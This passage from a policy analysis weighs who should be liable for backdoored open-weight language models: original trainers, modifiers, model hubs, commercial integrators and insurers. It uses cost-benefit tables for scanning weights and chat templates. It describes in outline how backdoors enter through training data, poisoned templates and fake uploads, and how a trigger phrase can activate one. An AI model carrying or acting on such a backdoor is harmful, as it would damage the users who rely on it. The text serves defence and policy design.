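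She would do better to win in Germany and then seek to enforce the judgment abroad. Japanese courts do not normally re-examine the merits of a foreign judgment, but they check that the defendant received proper notice, that the foreign court had jurisdiction, and that courts in that country would enforce a Japanese judgment. Chinese courts also enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a judgment from California.

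In the United States, enforcement depends on state law, and most states recognise foreign money judgments unless they offend public policy. The hub would argue that a judgment for hosting a user's file offends public policy. Congress adopted that policy for defamation in the SPEECH Act of 2010, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service if the judgment is inconsistent with Section 230. The customer could reasonably reply that Congress did not extend the rule to malware.

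The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention won't help her much. It applies between the EU and the United Kingdom, but not to China, Japan, Brazil or the United States. Its rule for tort judgments covers only personal injury and damage to tangible property, and only when the harmful act took place in the country that gave the judgment. Her German judgment against a British laboratory would meet neither condition, because her photographs were data and the laboratory trained the model in Britain. She could rarely use the convention's other routes, such as the defendant's agreement to the German court's jurisdiction.

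None of this is worth the legal fees for a loss of €1,500. Realistically, she needs a defendant with money in the EU, such as an importer or a hub with a European bank account. A Brazilian victim has an advantage because the Supreme Court's ruling requires platforms operating in Brazil to keep a representative there with the power to answer lawsuits, comply with court orders and pay financial penalties.

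## What each liability rule would lead trainers, modifiers and hubs to do

A woman in Munich who has lost €1,500 is very unlikely to sue a laboratory in China. Liability rules can still help her if they give someone a reason to catch the backdoor before she downloads the model. Whether they do depends on who could catch it, how much that would cost, and whether that party expects to pay damages.

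### Care, activity and defendants who cannot pay

Economists who study accident law usually ask first who could have reduced the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which takes this approach from the economist Steven Shavell, summarises it as placing liability on that party. If several parties could each reduce the harm, any of them that bears no liability will do too little to reduce it.

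Which party is best placed to act against a backdoor depends on where the backdoor is. Only the laboratory can read a contractor's examples before training, but an integrator can read a chat template in minutes.

Economists also distinguish how carefully people act from how often they do something risky. Under a negligence rule, a laboratory that tests each model properly pays nothing for the harm its tests miss, so it has no reason to release fewer models. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too and may release fewer. That is good if the extra models are worth little, but bad if the public gains far more from a free model than the laboratory earns from it.

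Neither rule works well on someone who cannot pay, whom economists call judgment-proof. If the engineer in Case B has savings of €10,000, a claim for €600,000 deters her little more than a claim for €10,000 would. Hua and Spier (2024) note in *Holding Platforms Liable* that people with limited assets tend to take too little care and do risky things too often. The attacker in Case C is the extreme example, because nobody can find the person to make a claim.

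### What a scan is worth

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 new models, of which five are poisoned. People download each of the five 500 times, and 2 percent of those downloads cause a loss of $5,000:

5 × 500 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $250,000

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a scan of the files around the weights costs 50 cents per model and prevents 60 percent of the harm, while a scan of the weights costs $20 per model and prevents 30 percent. The hub could also scan only the weights of its 1,000 most downloaded models, which account for 80 percent of the harm.

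| Check | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scan of every model | $50,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Weight scan of every model | $2,000,000 | $75,000 | −$1,925,000 |
| Weight scan of the 1,000 most downloaded | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The hub should therefore scan every model's files but only the most popular models' weights. If the two scans catch different backdoors, together they prevent $210,000 of harm at a cost of $70,000.

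Scanning all the weights would be worth the cost only if more than 133 models were poisoned, instead of five, or if the scan cost less than 75 cents per model. The case for the file scan is less secure than the case against scanning the weights, because the file scan is worthwhile with two poisoned models in 100,000 but not with one.

Malspark found far fewer malicious repositories than that, only five among 3.27 million. At 50 cents each, scanning them all would cost about $1.6 million and, on the example's other assumptions, prevent about $150,000 of harm. But Malspark looked only at templates. The fake Qwen2 models that Pluto Security found were downloaded more than 32,000 times, which would mean $3.2 million of harm on the same assumptions. Preventing 60 percent of that would cover the cost of the scan. Checking a short text file automatically also probably costs much less than 50 cents.

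False alarms would add to the cost. If the weight scanner wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of clean models, as in Bulut's test, and clearing each one cost $50 in labor, the full scan would cost another $110,000 and the limited scan another $1,100.

Attackers would also adapt to a hub that checks only popular models, since they can spread a backdoor across many obscure ones. The limited scan stops being worthwhile once the 1,000 most popular models account for less than about 27 percent of the harm. A hub can't tell on the first day which models will become popular, so it has to scan a model when its downloads rise, after some people already have it.

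The weakest assumption is that 2 percent of downloads cause a loss. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, warns that bots and automated tests inflate download counts, while a large deployment may count as a single download. The German integrator with 20,000 customers may have downloaded the engineer's model only once. If so, that one download cost the integrator's customers €600,000, more than the combined losses from all 2,500 downloads in the example.

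The hub pays for the scan, but the benefit goes to other people, so it may need a legal reason to act. Leaving Section 230 aside, an American judge could apply the test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. The hub would be negligent if it skipped the $50,000 file scan, but not the $2 million weight scan. Under strict liability, it would choose the same scans to reduce the damages it owes, but it would also pay for the $40,000 of harm they miss. Scans and damages together would cost only $1.10 per model, but a hub that earns nothing from most uploads might stop accepting the obscure ones.

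### Whether companies respond

A hub might scan anyway to keep its customers, but evidence from retail suggests this incentive can be weak. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no evidence that a US retailer's revenue fell after a large data breach.

There is also little direct evidence that liability changes companies' behaviour. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found little research on whether EU liability rules had done so. The nearest substitute is research on American laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen, and its findings conflict. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no measurable effect on breaches across different periods, types of firm and types of breach. *Privacy breaches and the effect of customer notification* found a significant fall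 in breaches, especially at firms that rely on sensitive customer data. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms became more likely to increase their spending on security, which fits either result because spending more does not guarantee fewer breaches. All three studies concern a duty to disclose, which is a milder threat than having to pay damages.

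Better evidence comes from websites that distribute software. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often publishers signed their work. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, publishers signed 97.1 percent of files in 2023. On Hugging Face, which took no position on signing, they signed 0.1 percent of changes, and only about a quarter of those signatures were valid. Neither famous attacks such as SolarWinds nor new government standards had a visible effect on signing.

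A comparison of four websites cannot prove that the rule caused the difference, and even on Maven Central more than a quarter of the signatures were invalid. Signing a model has also become easier since 2023. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of a free signing tool, and Google has since built the same standard into its model hub Kaggle, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Still, the gap between 97.1 and 0.1 percent suggests that uploaders do what a hub requires and little more. If so, a legal rule aimed at a few hubs could change what millions of people do, even if they never read the law.

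### Exempting people who give models away

An exemption makes the most sense for someone like the engineer in Case B, who earns nothing from her German version. Even a small legal risk might stop her from publishing it, and strict liability would not help her find the backdoor. Victims would also lose little from the exemption, since she could never have paid them €600,000.

Companies that charge for access can absorb liability more easily. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that is liable for accidents at the firms it supplies, and notes that the provider might easily pass the cost on through higher fees. Developers collect no fees on weights that people have already downloaded. De Gregorio argues that a broad duty of reasonable care favours closed models, because a developer who releases weights cannot see or control how people use them. California's SB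 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included such a duty.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) warns that restricting access to open models can drive their use into places nobody supervises. Its evidence is mostly about smuggled AI chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots, so it is a weak guide to the effects of liability, which doesn't ban anything. But a hobbyist who fears a lawsuit could well move her models from a hub that scans uploads to a file-sharing site.

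The exemption does harm if it also covers the laboratory in Case A, as Choi's comparison with charitable immunity suggests, because the only party able to read the contractor's examples would then have no financial reason to do so.

A company excluded from the exemption might try to restructure to qualify. It could give its weights to a non-profit foundation with almost no assets. The foundation would publish them while the company kept selling hosting and support. The PLD's presumption in favour of non-profits would not necessarily protect the foundation, because a court could consider who paid for the training and who profits from the downloads, and treat the release as the company's own.

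Anonymity is harder to deal with because nobody can sue an uploader they cannot identify. A careless volunteer can still be liable in negligence, so they have a reason to stay anonymous. A legislature could limit the exemption to people who have confirmed their identity to the hub. The hub would keep the name confidential unless a court ordered disclosure, and the public page could still show a pseudonym.

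### Making original trainers strictly liable

A laboratory that finds a backdoor before release protects every later user of the model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that AI developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less as models become more autonomous, or as the gap between what the developer and the operator know grows. Both conditions hold for an assistant that pays bills on its own, using weights that nobody can read.

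Under this rule, a laboratory would have good reason to read what its contractors deliver and keep records of it. It might also release less. Because it cannot recall copies of a model or find out how many households depend on them, a popular free model would bring potentially unlimited liability and no matching income. A large company could cover this liability with income from its paid services, but a university spin-off probably could not. Trout accepts that liability creates barriers to entry, but cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. That argument will not reassure people who value open models for helping small firms compete. Williams and colleagues see a similar risk in regulation, because trainers who must prevent harm from other people's modifications may restrict modification too much.

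Much of this objection disappears if a laboratory is liable only for backdoors in the files it released itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a general version of this rule, making whoever controls a layer of an AI system liable for failures in that layer. The laboratory would then pay in Cases A and B, but not for the attacker's copy in Case C or for an integrator's reckless permissions.

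A cap on damages would make the remaining risk easier to insure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents in the United States and requires reactor operators to carry insurance. A model is harder to insure than a reactor because nobody knows how many copies are running or what they are connected to. Victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

The rule would also affect laboratories unevenly, because a Chinese laboratory with no assets in Europe could ignore a German judgment that its French competitor would have to obey. If integrators were not liable themselves, they would have no legal reason to prefer the French model, and the rule might mainly hurt the laboratory that complied with it.

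### Making hubs gatekeepers

Hua and Spier's economic model shows when a platform should pay for harm that its users cause. The platform connects the public with both safe and harmful firms. It can raise the price it charges firms, or spend money on finding and blocking the harmful ones. If harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, holding them liable is enough to deter them. If they can't, making the platform liable gives it a reason to deter them with a higher price or to find and block them. Case C fits the second situation because the attacker has disappeared.

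Charging uploaders more would not help a model hub much. A higher fee deters harmful firms only if they gain less from joining than honest firms do, but a thief expects to gain more from an upload than a hobbyist does. A $10 fee would drive away the engineer long before it stopped Mir2k. The hub's remaining option is to check uploads, which it is well placed to do because it already holds every file.

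A liable hub may check or delete too much. If it must pay for every poisoned model it misses but not for the clean ones it deletes, it will tend to delete any model that looks doubtful. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability may be lower than the full uncompensated harm, because the platform does not take full account of what the firms gain.

Copyright law provides some evidence of this. In 2004 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, posted a public-domain text with ten internet providers, then complained in the name of an invented copyright holder. Seven providers removed the text. A much larger American study in 2016 found that nearly a third of takedown requests were of doubtful validity, though it counted requests, not wrongful removals. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) reports that automatic filters cannot yet apply concepts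 such as parody, so they fail to recognise lawful uses. A malware scanner may similarly fail to distinguish a labelled research sample from a malicious model.

The problem is probably smaller for chat templates than in copyright, because a programmer can confirm a malicious template by reading it, while deciding whether a parody is lawful may take a lawyer. For weights, the problem could be worse than in copyright, since nearly every alert would be false. A sensible gatekeeper rule would therefore make hubs liable for skipping inexpensive file checks and for ignoring confirmed reports, and place liability for backdoors in weights on someone else.

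*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that compulsory liability for online marketplaces can help or hurt consumers. It is more likely to help if the platform has weak market power, and less likely if the platform sells its own goods. Hugging Face looks like a poor candidate for liability on both counts, because it dominates its market and may soon belong to Nvidia, which publishes its own models there. But Zennyo also finds that liability does more good when it encourages a platform to screen sellers who could not pay damages, and hubs need to screen attackers in the same way.

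A stricter hub may also drive attackers to other hubs. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful services, describes how such models spread across platforms and evade the hubs' rules. It recommends that hubs investigate the referral links and payment channels that such campaigns share, and that companies check a model before running it. Hubs could also exchange fingerprints of files they have confirmed as malicious. If they had done this in November, Ollama could have blocked the copy that Cornelißen found there.

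### Making the first commercial integrator pay

In the German example, the first commercial integrator is the thirty-employee company, which would owe the full €600,000. Its customers know its name, it can include the risk in its price, and it decides what the assistant may do without asking.

The rule would encourage some checks more than others. Suppose the company's chosen model has the same chance of being poisoned as the uploads in the worked example, 5 in 100,000. A file scan would then save the company an average of €18:

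€600,000 × 0.00005 × 0.6 = €18

That is well worth 50 cents. A weight scan would cost about €20 and save only €9, so the company could reasonably skip it unless it had more than about 45,000 customers or reason to distrust the publisher.

The integrator has good reason to look for poisoned templates but little reason to look for poisoned weights. If the laboratory is not liable, it has no legal reason to look for poisoned weights either. Integrators could in theory press laboratories to check their training data by choosing those that do, but a small company that downloads a free model has no bargaining power.

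The usual answer is to let the integrator recover its money from the laboratory. This gives the laboratory a reason to check its data, and customers still deal with only one company. But it fails if the licence excludes the integrator's claim, so a legislature that chose this rule should make such terms unenforceable when they protect a large commercial laboratory.

Under a 2026 law that replaced Colorado's AI Act, courts instead divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains. The rule covers only discrimination claims that arise from certain automated decisions. Applying it to backdoors would give both the laboratory and the integrator a reason to be careful. But somebody would have to prove each party's share of the fault, which could easily cost more than one customer's photographs are worth.

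An integrator rule also doesn't help people who download a model directly, like the man in Case C, who installed the poisoned copy himself.

### Whether anyone will insure the risk

A claim for €600,000 could bankrupt a company with thirty employees, so the integrator rule depends heavily on insurance. Insurers could also reward care by charging less to companies that check their templates. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the American think tank CSIS, similarly argues that insurance can turn new safety measures into industry standards.

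American insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers businesses that injure people or damage their property. One is specifically for product claims. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The number of filings does not show how many businesses have lost cover. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses, did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

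These clauses change little for lost photographs, because the standard American policy already excludes damage to electronic data. They would matter if a poisoned model made a household robot injure somebody. An integrator worried about data would look to cyber or professional liability insurance. According to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over coverage. One insurer, Berkley, has written what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for several types of policy, including professional liability.

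Insurers have reason to worry about covering AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a price. A backdoor in a popular model could let one attacker cause such claims deliberately by sending the trigger phrase to every customer on the same day.

Insurers may sell the excluded cover separately. Lyons compares the exclusions to those that insurers introduced for hacking about twenty years ago, before they sold separate cyber policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no insurer yet offered a state-approved replacement policy in August 2026. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026,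 *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Until replacement policies exist, a small integrator might close after its first large claim and leave its customers to share its remaining assets.

### Protection in return for signing, records or scanning

A legislature could also protect people from liability if they take specified precautions. De Gregorio proposes safe harbours, or incentives such as tax credits and grants, for developers who follow good practice in testing, transparency and release. A small developer would gain certainty from a safe harbour, because a list of steps is easier to follow than a duty to be reasonable.

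Some American states' data-breach laws take this approach by excusing a company from notifying people if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies in those states invested more in encryption. But a 2011 study of hospitals by the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that encryption was not associated with fewer publicised data losses, and that losses from internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Organisations may take the precaution that earns legal protection and neglect other precautions.

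Signing would be a poor condition for general protection from liability. The free signing tool accepts certificates that publishers create themselves, so even an anonymous attacker could qualify. The condition suits Case D better, because a laboratory that signed every release and told users how to check the signatures could fairly be protected from claims over unsigned files on its page.

Requiring records of a model's origins would exclude most of today's uploaders. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6 percent named the model they came from and 7.1 percent named their training data. Some of the models that named no parent don't have one. The engineer could name her model's parent in a minute, but she could not list the training data because the laboratory keeps it secret. A fair condition would require only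 the fingerprint of the version she started from and a description of what she added.

A stricter condition would require modifiers to record enough for someone else to repeat their compression. At present, none of the 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample would meet it, partly because the usual file format has no field for the software settings involved. But the original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of them, and a single software setting made the results identical on all the machines tested, with almost no loss of quality. The condition could therefore become practical quite soon, though meeting it would clear only the modifier, not the laboratory.

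Section 230 protects an American hub whether or not it scans its files, so Congress could limit that protection to hubs that run basic file checks. Congress would have to keep the list of required checks up to date, since a list written in 2025 would probably have left out chat templates. A small university archive might struggle to build its own scanner, but it could use free tools such as the one Fogel and colleagues released.

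Any of these conditions would be hardest on people who cannot or will not identify themselves, such as a dissident who publishes a model in a language her government suppresses. Any of them would also affect thousands of useful older models that their makers no longer maintain. Williams and colleagues doubt that one set of rules can suit every modifier and would start with voluntary guidance.

In principle, an uploader who fails a condition loses only the special protection and can still publish. But if a hub's protection depended on its uploaders' paperwork, the hub would probably refuse every model that lacked it, and the condition would become a ban. A legislature can avoid this by making the hub's protection depend only on what the hub itself does, such as scanning files and acting on reports.
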